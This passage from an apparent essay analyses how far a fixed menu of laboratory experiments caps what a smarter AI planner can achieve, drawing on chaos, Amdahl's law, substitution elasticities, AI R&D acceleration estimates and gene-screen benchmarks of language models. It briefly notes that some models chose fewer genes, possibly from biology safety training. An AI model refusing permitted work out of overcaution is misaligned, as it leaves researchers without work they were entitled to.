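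A better world model also brings the planner closer to the limit without raising it. The formula includes a term for what the controller knows about the system's state, but none for how well it understands what its actions do. A planner that knows exactly where the sample is but is wrong about which way the carousel turns will usually move the sample to the wrong place.

Even a planner that understands everything may fall well short of the limit if the available actions are crude. *Proof Explained* describes a system with 32 equally likely states, or 5 bits of uncertainty. The controller names a state, and if the system is in that state, it moves to a fixed target state. Otherwise nothing changes. Without feedback, a controller can remove at most 1 bit from any starting distribution. A controller that sees the first four of the state's five binary digits still has to guess the last one. If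 it always guesses 1, it removes about 2.17 bits, although the theorem allows up to 1 + 4 = 5.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that the limit applies to a single action. A planner with 100 runs can observe the system again before each one, so the total can be much higher. Entropy, like optimization power and empowerment, also doesn't measure how much an outcome matters.

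### Chaos and the length of a forecast

Information about some systems goes out of date very quickly. In a chaotic system, a small error in the measured starting point grows exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀ and it grows at a rate L, the error after a time *t* is:

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(L × t)

A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ. That gives a forecast horizon of:

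T = (1/L) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only ln(1,000)/L, or about 6.9/L, to the prediction horizon, where L is the rate at which errors grow. If L is 1 per day, that adds about 6.9 days, and a further thousandfold improvement adds another 6.9. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that this limits how far ahead any intelligence can predict. Every measuring device has some error, and quantum physics rules out perfect precision even in principle.

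In Heninger's (2023) pinball example, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk on the table, so an error the width of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. An error of a tenth of a millimetre, a million times as large, reaches that size after about 3.4 bounces. A millionfold improvement in measurement therefore makes the forecast only about 3.5 times as long.

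A menu makes this limit stricter because it fixes the instruments. The planner can average repeated readings, but random error falls only with the square root of their number. If it used all 100 runs on one quantity, its estimate would become ten times as precise, which would extend the forecast by 2.3/L. A thousandfold improvement would take a million runs. Averaging also doesn't correct an instrument that always reads too high, and it fails if the system changes before the planner can take a second reading.

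These limits may matter less than they seem to. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the same argument would rule out successful human planning, yet people make plans that work in the same chaotic world. They rely on its predictable parts, and nobody has shown that they have already found all of them. One reader commenting online on Heninger and Johnson's essay adds that a good planner would choose plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable when its exact path does not, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

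Much of laboratory chemistry is predictable in this way. A yield is an average over an enormous number of molecules, so the chaotic motion of individual molecules rarely affects it. Chaos is a bigger problem for turbulent mixing and some oscillating reactions. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate the people who read its results.

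A planner can sometimes control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically but stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough. A planner limited to a fixed menu can do this only if one of the protocols vibrates the support.

Feedback offers another way to control chaos, but it needs a constant supply of new information. Touchette and Lloyd apply their theorem to the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaos:

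xₙ₊₁ = r × xₙ × (1 − xₙ)

When r is 4, uncertainty about x doubles at each step on average, so the controller loses 1 bit of information about x per step. If every available action leaves the system this chaotic, the controller needs at least 1 new bit per step to keep that uncertainty from growing. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives a related limit from the rate at which a system's entropy changes without control.

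A planner restricted to a fixed menu can get new information only from the permitted measurements. Suppose uncertainty about a reaction doubles every minute, and the only suitable instrument takes ten minutes to return a reading that narrows the state to one of 1,024 equal ranges. The reading provides 10 bits of information, but the growing uncertainty has cancelled all 10 by the time it arrives. A more intelligent planner would be no better off, although a faster instrument would help either planner.

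## Throughput, time and material as limits on any planner

A slow instrument holds back every planner equally, and so do slow reactions and small stocks of material. Proponents of the ceiling view expect these physical limits to matter more as planners improve, because good thinking stops being the scarce resource. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), makes a general version of this argument. He runs the AI company Anthropic, and he borrows the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that is short of data may gain little from more intelligence. He lists five factors that limit intelligence in this way, and each has a counterpart in a laboratory with a fixed menu:

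| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | On a fixed menu |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | A day's incubation takes a day |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few data to choose between them | Only the permitted measurements provide data |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Forecasts of some reactions soon go out of date |
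| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements | People decide what goes on the list |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Two millilitres cannot become three |

Amodei still expects greater intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. For example, an AI system might develop a test on cells in a dish that replaces a test on live animals. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

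A fixed menu blocks most of these routes, because a new technique requires a new protocol, which the planner can suggest but not carry out. The menu therefore keeps the planner in what Amodei regards as the short run, when other factors limit intelligence the most. It also makes the limits easier to identify, because the incubation time is written in the protocol. Outside the menu, it is hard to be confident that nobody will ever find a way to speed up a slow process. The planner can still use any shortcut already on the menu, such as a one-hour measurement that predicts the result of a one-day test.

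### How much time perfect planning can save

The scarcest input determines how many runs a campaign can include:

number of runs = the smaller of (days × runs per day) and (material ÷ material per run)

Suppose the laboratory in the running example completes four runs a day for 25 days. That makes 100 runs, which is also the most that the 2,000 microlitres of material allow. Doubling the length of the campaign would add no runs, because the material would run out on the 25th day.

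Time also limits how often the planner can respond to results. If each run takes five days and the laboratory carries out 20 at once, it completes 100 runs in 25 days, but the planner sees results only five times. Five rounds can be enough, as in the earlier example of a chain of 1,024 causes, but no planner can add rounds through better reasoning. GPT-5's campaign with Ginkgo Bioworks, for instance, went through six rounds in six months.

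Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the most that faster planning can save. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 days of planning and 70 of running experiments. If planning becomes *s* times as fast, the project takes 70 + 30/s days. In general, if planning is a fraction *p* of the project:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

Planning ten times as fast cuts the project from 100 days to 73, a speed-up of 1.37 times. Instant planning would cut it to 70 days, so faster planning alone can't speed up the project by more than about 1.43 times.

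The limit depends on how the laboratory currently spends its time. If robots reduced the 70 days of experiments to 7, planning would take 30 of the remaining 37 days, and instant planning could make the project 5.3 times as fast. Faster equipment therefore raises the limit and increases the advantage of a faster planner.

The calculation also assumes that the planner carries out the same runs as before, but a better planner may need fewer. If it plans instantly and needs only a fifth of the runs, the original project takes 14 days, about 7 times as fast. This improvement has a limit too. Suppose the 70 days cover 100 runs and the task requires at least ten, the number needed to find one active sample among 1,024 with pooled tests. No planner could then finish in less than 7 days, so the project could be at most about 14 times as fast.

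### When thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law treats planning and experiments as separate jobs, but a planner can often think harder in order to run less. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If E is the number of experiments, L is the amount of thinking and *a* is the weight on experiments, the output Y is:

Y = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

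The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and ρ is negative. As thinking increases, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches a fixed limit of a^(1/ρ) × E. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, ρ is positive, and output grows without limit. Output also grows without limit when σ is exactly 1, where the function becomes Y = E^a × L^(1 − a).

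For example, suppose experiments and thinking have equal weight and output starts at 1. The table shows what happens when thinking increases while experiments stay fixed:

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
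| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 | No limit |

Amdahl's law is the same function with σ = 0.5, where the weights are the shares of time. In the formula for the number of runs, time and material are perfect complements, because extra time is useless once the material is gone. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about the value of σ for thinking, which makes a large difference.

A limit can be high. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments (σ) is 0.8, unlimited thinking multiplies output by 16, and if it is 0.9, by 512. Showing that thinking and experiments are complements therefore establishes only that a ceiling exists, which could have been known without that result.

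Output on a fixed menu cannot grow without limit, whatever the value of σ, because it cannot exceed the number of runs times the highest yield of any run. A σ above 1 can describe how results improve only while the planner is well below that maximum.

In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Kording argues that the value of intelligence depends on physical complements. He describes a model he developed with the economist Ioana Marinescu, which divides the economy into work that needs only information and work that needs a physical presence. If physical capacity is fixed, the returns to more intelligence level off. Kording compares this to a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who still couldn't catch every ball because arms move only so fast.

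The essay gives no estimate of σ, although Kording considers it the key parameter and complains that nobody is measuring it. He says some settings of the model produce runaway growth and others barely any change, but thinks the most realistic ones fall in between. The model is also mainly about wages. One reader objected that intelligence may be what currently limits robots, in which case better AI would soon increase physical capacity too. The objection is reasonable for an economic forecast but matters less for an experiment menu, because the planner cannot redesign the laboratory's robots.

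There are also reasons to doubt that strong complements describe research in general. A function with a firm limit implies that adding researchers to a science stops helping beyond some point, and no science has clearly reached that point. It would also be a coincidence if the limit were just above what people achieve today. A civilization that thought much more slowly than ours would presumably gain a lot by reaching our speed, so anyone who expects the gains to stop at our speed needs to explain why. A menu can supply an explanation, such as a maximum yield per run, but only for quantities that its designers can bound.

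### Estimates from AI research

AI companies provide some data on σ because they spend money on both researchers and computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying far more of it per researcher, the two inputs are probably substitutes.

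This method gave σ = 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes. But the most advanced AI models also grew during the period, so testing an idea at full scale required a much larger experiment. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near that scale instead of raw computing power, they got σ = −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

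The two results support opposite sides of the dispute, and neither is reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages, and they assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training did, a ratio based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could be badly wrong, because it makes the number of full-scale experiments constant throughout the data.

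The second version is nevertheless closer to a laboratory menu. An AI researcher who cannot run a large experiment can often learn something from a small one. On a menu, the size of each run is fixed unless the authors have approved a smaller version. The planner can still substitute thinking for experiments by choosing its runs more carefully, so σ need not be zero.

Most later forecasts have had to assume an answer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the length of tasks AI can do to growth in computing power, using a model that rules out runaway progress from software alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold progress back, but leaves this out of its model.

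Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa analysed this figure in a note for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double total output, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that the other work is not a strict bottleneck. With σ = 1, research output would have grown by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

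Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. This conclusion depends on each line of new code being as useful as each line of old code. If code now takes so little effort that people write it for ideas they would once have rejected, the increase in code is much weaker evidence about research output.

### Drawing many experiments and running the best

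The main argument against a low physical cap is that experiments differ greatly in value. A planner with good research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to investigate and which experiments to run, can get more from the same number of runs. *Pseudocode for the model*, a set of unfinished notes on forecasting AI progress, represents this skill with a single number, T. A team draws T experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the one with the highest value per hour of staff time, so a team with a taste of 100 considers 100 experiments for each one it runs.

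The benefit of better taste in choosing experiments depends on how the experiments' values are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold improvement in taste adds less than the one before.

The notes instead use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed, so most experiments have modest value and a few are worth far more. The table compares this with a case where experiments have an average value of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The lognormal values have a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm. For the lognormal case, the table gives a typical result (the geometric mean), because rare successes inflate the ordinary average.

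| Taste (T) | Best value, normal | Typical best value, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 47 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 123 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 256 |

A planner with a taste of 1,000 gets 1.65 times as much value from a run as a random planner if the values of experiments are normally distributed, and about 26 times as much if they are lognormally distributed. The view that a fixed menu constrains a more capable planner less is therefore much stronger when a few experiments account for most of the value.

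A finite menu stops this growth. In the running example, the planner has no more runs to draw after considering all 500. The best of 500 is worth about 16.1 in the normal case and typically 208 in the lognormal one, so a planner could reach the last row of the table only with an unusually good menu.

A laboratory that tightens the budget reduces what its planner can make in total, but it also makes the result depend more on the planner's skill. Suppose the goal is to find the single most valuable run. In the lognormal case with a budget of one, a planner with no taste, which picks at random, typically gets a run worth 10, while a perfect planner gets one worth 208, about 21 times as much. With a budget of 100, the random planner can try 100 different runs and keep the best, which is typically worth 123, so the perfect planner's advantage falls to 1.7 times.

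These figures assume that the runs do not interact. If one run's product can feed the next, the planner can choose among about 10²⁷⁰ sequences of runs, and the pool of 500 no longer limits how much it can gain from better judgment. The time and material available still limit what the best sequence can produce.

The model also assumes that the planner values every experiment it considers correctly. Suppose its predictions are only correlated with the true values, with a correlation *r*. When both are normally distributed, the expected gain shrinks in proportion:

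expected gain = r × expected gain with perfect judgement

Considering more experiments helps a planner much less if it can't reliably tell which ones are good. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual results, choosing from 1,000 experiments gains it about 1.6 standard deviations, only slightly more than a planner with perfect predictions gains by choosing from ten.

### How good AI models' taste is

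*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts research taste at the centre of its forecast. In this model, better coding matters less and less once a project runs short of computing power for experiments, but better taste can still speed up progress because it increases the value of each experiment. In some simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last. In others, taste improves too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, and progress slows until more computing power arrives.

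The forecasts are very uncertain, and many of the parameters are intuitive guesses. With one forecaster's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that AI will go from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance that it will do so within three. He raises these to 30% and 60% to allow for factors outside the model, one of which is that projects with a vast supply of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer computing experiments. A planner with a fixed menu can make this switch only if the menu already includes such research.

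There is little direct evidence that AI models have good taste. One early test used 38 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning, ranked by how quickly other researchers cited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking from a description of each paper's approach. Citation rate is a flawed measure of a paper's value, and much more capable models have since appeared.

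More recently, in *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and AI models have to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

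Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and every other model was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which suggests that longer reasoning can sometimes improve a planner's taste. But with only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from chance.

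Some of the errors may be easy to fix. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

In the model of taste, scores like these correspond to correlations between predicted and true values. If both are normally distributed, a judge with a correlation of 0.3 picks the better of two random experiments 60% of the time, and a judge with a correlation of 0.75 does so 77% of the time. On a menu of 500 runs, the first judge's favourite would have a true value 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 2.3 for the second judge's and about 3.0 for a perfect judge's. A planner that improved from 60% to 77% would therefore gain a lot, and further improvement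 would add less.

The TASTE scores can't go directly into this calculation, because the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed, and because its pairs have unusually large differences in quality. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Taste is easier to measure on a laboratory menu, where people can do all 500 runs and compare the results with the planner's predictions.

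### Faster research at Anthropic

If thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, AI companies should be among the first to benefit, since their own models can do more and more of the thinking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one such company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

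The main measurement, based on benchmark scores, showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reports no evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments, or any other bottleneck it considered, would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times as more information arrived. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

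The absence of an obvious bottleneck supports the weakening view, but other figures suggest strong diminishing returns. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right and progress had only doubled, most of the extra productivity would not have sped up progress. A CES function with equal weights and σ = 0.5 would give 1.8 times the output for 12 times the thinking. The comparison is loose, because the productivity figure comes partly from informal polls and staff may well have overestimated AI's help.

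Anthropic's experiments did not stay fixed during this period, either. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, but research also uses computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which:

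progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Under this formula, doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the rate takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

Anthropic's researchers and AI models can write new experiments, shrink expensive ones and run more of them when the company buys more chips. A laboratory planner with 100 runs and a fixed list of 500 experiments could improve only by choosing better from the list. If Tadepalli's formula applied to it, ten times the effective labour would give about 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times would give about 13, until the planner reached the most progress the menu allows.

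## Tests of different planners on the same menu

To find out how much a better planner gets from a fixed menu, researchers can keep the menu and budget the same and change only the planner. Most studies of this kind replay old data. Every run on the menu has already been done, so when a planner picks one, the software looks up the recorded result. Researchers can easily repeat a campaign hundreds of times, and because they know every result, they can work out the best any planner could do with that menu. But replaying leaves out failed runs, drifting instruments and other laboratory problems, so planners may do better in these tests than they would in practice.

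### Faster results and better results

There are two common ways to compare a planner with a reference planner, which is usually random choice:

acceleration factor = runs the reference planner needs ÷ runs the better planner needs, to reach the same result

enhancement factor = better planner's best result ÷ reference planner's best result, after the same number of runs

Suppose random choice finds a yield of 50% after 10 runs and takes 60 runs to reach 60%, while a better planner reaches 60% after 10 runs. The acceleration factor is 60 runs ÷ 10 runs = 6, but the enhancement factor after 10 runs is only 60% ÷ 50% = 1.2.

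Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected 63 comparisons from 42 studies of automated materials laboratories. The better planner was usually some form of Bayesian optimization. The acceleration factor had a median of 6, ranged from 1.3 to 100, and tended to be higher when the planner had more settings to vary. The lowest value came from a simulated search for the best temperature, the only setting, in which human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10.

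The median of 6 is only a rough guide, because the studies used different reference planners and different targets. It may also be too high, because only about 40% of the self-driving laboratory studies that Adesiji and colleagues examined made any comparison with a reference planner, and researchers have less reason to publish an unimpressive result.

The enhancement factor typically rose at first, peaked after 10 to 20 runs for each setting the planner could vary, and then shrank as random choice caught up. The running example shows how quickly this can happen. Let F(y) be the share of runs on the menu with a result no better than y. After *n* random runs, the best result so far is typically the value yₙ for which:

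F(yₙ)ⁿ = 1/2

The best of ten random runs typically ranks in the top 6.7% of the menu, or about 33rd of 500. The best of a hundred typically ranks in the top 0.7%, or third or fourth. A perfect planner with a budget of 100 runs can therefore improve on random choice only by the difference between the third- or fourth-best run and the best one.

That difference depends on the menu. Adesiji and colleagues define a menu's contrast as:

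contrast = best value ÷ median value

The contrast, the ratio of a menu's best value to its median, is the largest possible enhancement factor, because a single random run typically gives the median value and no planner can exceed the best. If the median yield on a menu is 50% and the best is 90%, no planner can do more than 1.8 times as well as random choice. A few random runs are enough to estimate the median, but the contrast is usually unknown in advance because the best value is what the campaign is trying to find.

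The highest enhancement factor in the review was 23, for a planner choosing among catalysts for producing oxygen. On toughness data for a structure called a crossed barrel, two planners reached only 1.1 and 1.2. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is based on the share of top catalysts found and the other two compare the best toughness. Still, a twentyfold difference between menus is much larger than most differences between planners on the same menu.

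A planner can have a high acceleration factor but a low enhancement factor. Gongora and colleagues, who produced the crossed-barrel data, found tougher structures than a 600-point grid search had, with 18 times fewer experiments, but their enhancement factor over random choice was only about 1.2. In tests by Liang and colleagues on similar toughness data, three algorithms had acceleration factors of 2, 4 and 8. On menus like this, a more capable planner mostly saves time. The menu's authors would have reason to worry about its final result only if a slower planner had too few experiments to reach the same result.

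Adesiji and colleagues checked this explanation in simulations with two settings and a single peak. When they changed only the contrast, the best enhancement factor rose with the logarithm of the contrast but occurred after about the same number of runs. When they kept the contrast fixed and narrowed the peak, the planner needed more runs and its greatest advantage over random choice grew. Noisy measurements barely affected that advantage, but on the narrowest peaks they greatly increased the number of runs needed to reach it.

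The review also describes a test in which 50 expert chemists and an optimization algorithm chose conditions for the same reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they knew some chemistry and the algorithm knew none. By the 15th experiment the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Later in the campaign, careful use of the results mattered more than prior knowledge.

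### Language models that ignored their results

Most tests of language models as planners involve genes. Researchers use CRISPR to switch off (or sometimes turn up) one gene in a group of cells, then measure what changes. A gene is a hit if altering its activity has the effect they are looking for, such as making immune cells produce more or less of a signalling protein. The menu is a list of genes, and each run tests one of them.

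In *BioDiscoveryAgent*, Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave this task to nine language models. In each of five rounds, a model chose 128 genes and then saw the results. Seven of the nine found more hits than the best existing Bayesian optimization method. The strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 21% more on average, or about 17 extra hits per dataset. Its lead was largest in the early rounds, when the Bayesian methods had little data to learn from.

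Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether such models learn anything from the results. They gave some models shuffled results, so that each gene appeared with another gene's outcome. A planner that was learning from the results should do worse with false ones. The table shows the average number of hits from 640 genes tested, across five datasets:

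| Planner | Hits |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 30 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled results | 54 |
| Linear UCB (a statistical rule) | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with nearest-neighbour search | 87 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with nearest-neighbour search | 83 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well when given false results as when given true ones, so its advantage over the smaller models came from its prior knowledge of genes. Linear UCB, which selects genes whose predicted effect is high or uncertain, found far more hits than any of the three language models did alone.

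Gupta and colleagues then combined the two approaches. In each round, the language model named five promising genes, and an ordinary algorithm tested the remaining genes most similar to them. With this help, a small Llama model did about as well as Claude 4 Sonnet. However, the comparison depends on the instructions. When the models gave only their choices, without explanation, Claude 4 Sonnet found 91 hits and Llama found 74. Even so, adding a simple algorithm made more difference than using a much more capable model.

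### A newer model that used them

A March 2026 test of two more recent models gave a different result. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) used microscope data on cells with one gene switched off. The planner had to find hits, meaning genes that significantly changed one feature of the cells' appearance, such as the brightness of a stain in the nucleus. It could test 1,000 genes from a menu of about 8,000, in ten rounds of 100. The researchers repeated the task ten times for each of ten features. Choosing genes at random found 11.0 hits on average.

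| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results shown | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| True results shown | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| Shuffled results shown | Not tested | 18.4 |
| Fuller results and a list of hypotheses | Not tested | 31.4 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 did equally well when neither saw any results. Seeing results helped Sonnet 4.5 little, but Sonnet 4.6 found nearly nine more hits. Shuffling the results removed this gain. On the three features with the fewest hits, Sonnet 4.6 did clearly worse with shuffled results than with none, because it used runs to follow up misleading results.

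Wainrib and colleagues conclude that models learn from experimental results only above some threshold of capability, but the weaker model had a more basic problem. When it could see the results, 45% of the genes it chose were not on the menu. They were real genes, often from the right families, but the software replaced most of them with random ones. The share of invalid choices rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth. For Sonnet 4.6, an average of 9% of choices were invalid.

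Roughly, if 45% of Sonnet 4.5's 1,000 runs were random, they would have produced about 5 hits, leaving 16.8 hits from about 550 deliberate choices, or 3.1 per hundred. Sonnet 4.6 got 28.3 hits from about 910 deliberate choices, which is also 3.1 per hundred. The newer model still deserves some credit for skill, because it kept up the same rate over many more choices, and a planner normally uses up its best candidates first. But much of the improvement could have come from keeping to the menu. Wainrib and colleagues note that the two models differ in several ways, so nobody can attribute the whole gain to any single difference.

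Richer reasoning added much less. In the most elaborate version, Sonnet 4.6 also saw how each gene affected other features of the cell and kept a list of hypotheses that it revised after each round, but it found only 2.1 more hits than with the simpler method. One reason was that the simpler method already exploited its successes well. After finding a hit in a group of proteins that work together, it tested the rest of the group and could often finish before the budget ran out. The elaborate version could also connect genes from unrelated groups that had similar effects on the cell, but the library contained few additional targets of that kind.

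### Twenty screens and a dozen language models

*AssayBench-Loop* is a larger test of the same kind, which Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, introduced in September 2026. It draws on 1,389 past gene screens and uses 20 of them as the test. In each one, the planner chooses 1,000 genes from roughly 20,000, in ten rounds of 100. The main score is:

enrichment factor = hits found ÷ hits that random choice would be expected to find

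Choosing at random therefore scores about 1. Invented gene names and unfilled places count as wasted runs, but choices of real genes that the original screen did not measure are left out of the score.

Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, scored 2.65, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.81. The best combined system scored 5.67 and found 27.7% of the hits after testing about 5% of the genes. For five of the language models, Edwards and colleagues also ran a version that showed which genes the model had already tested but not which ones were hits:

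| Model | With results | Without results | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 0.31 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 0.33 |

All five models gained about 0.3 from seeing the results, so the stronger models benefited no more than the weakest. If using feedback requires a minimum level of capability, even the weakest model has it. Nearly all of the difference between the models comes from what they know before the campaign starts.

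Some of that knowledge may be memory of published results, because the 20 test screens come from 2022 and 2023 papers that the language models may have read during training. Wainrib and colleagues raise the same concern about their own data. A planner that remembers the results needs no skill at choosing experiments, but it would lose that advantage on a new problem. Edwards and colleagues also selected screens on which an existing language model could predict some hits, which probably made the test easier for language models than a random sample would have been.

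The scores also depend on how many genes a model names, not just on its capability. A model that names too few would score badly even if all its choices were good. Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 often named fewer than 100 genes in a round, possibly because of safety training related to biology.

The combined system uses a language model for the first three rounds and AssayFormer for the other seven. AssayFormer is a small neural network that Edwards and colleagues trained on 1,349 earlier screens to choose genes based on earlier results. On its own, it scored 4.83, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has only 4.4 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as Qwen3.6-27B. The language model chose better at the start, but AssayFormer improved more as results came in, much as the algorithm overtook the chemists in the reaction test.

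Giving AssayFormer nearly 40 times as many parameters did not help. Giving it more past screens to learn from more than doubled its score, and the improvement had not levelled off when the data ran out. This supports the weakening view, because the budget limits only the runs in the current campaign, while a planner can also learn from thousands of runs that other people have already done. As that record grows, a planner can achieve more with the same menu and budget. The earlier guarantee that a greedy planner gets at least 63% of the best value does not limit this gain, because it compares planners with the same world model.

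A larger budget reduces the differences between planners. When the researchers let AssayFormer continue to 10,000 genes, about half the genome, versions with very different amounts of training performed similarly.

### Feedback from 96 results at a time

In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (November 2026), Zeng and Luo found that the benefit of repeated feedback was too small to detect. They used data on how small changes to a protein affect how well it works. A campaign started with 96 measurements and added 96 in each of six rounds, for a total of 672. A small statistical model predicted which changes would work best. Claude Opus 5 could use a fixed list of options to adjust that model's settings and the rule for choosing the next measurements.

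One of the two scores was the share of the best unmeasured changes that appeared among the model's top 96 predictions. These are the averages over 36 sets of protein data:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No adjustments, random measurements | 34.9% |
| No adjustments, fixed UCB rule | 38.3% |
| Opus 5 chooses only the measurement rule | 37.7% |
| Opus 5 adjusts everything, once | 39.0% |
| Opus 5 adjusts everything, every round | 39.1% |
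| Opus 5 adjusts only the statistical model, fixed UCB rule | 40.6% |

Opus 5 was no better at choosing measurements than a fixed rule, and six rounds of feedback did no better than a single recommendation at the start. Opus 5 did help by improving the statistical model. Giving it full control did not beat random adjustments on the main score, which measured how well the predictions ranked all the changes.

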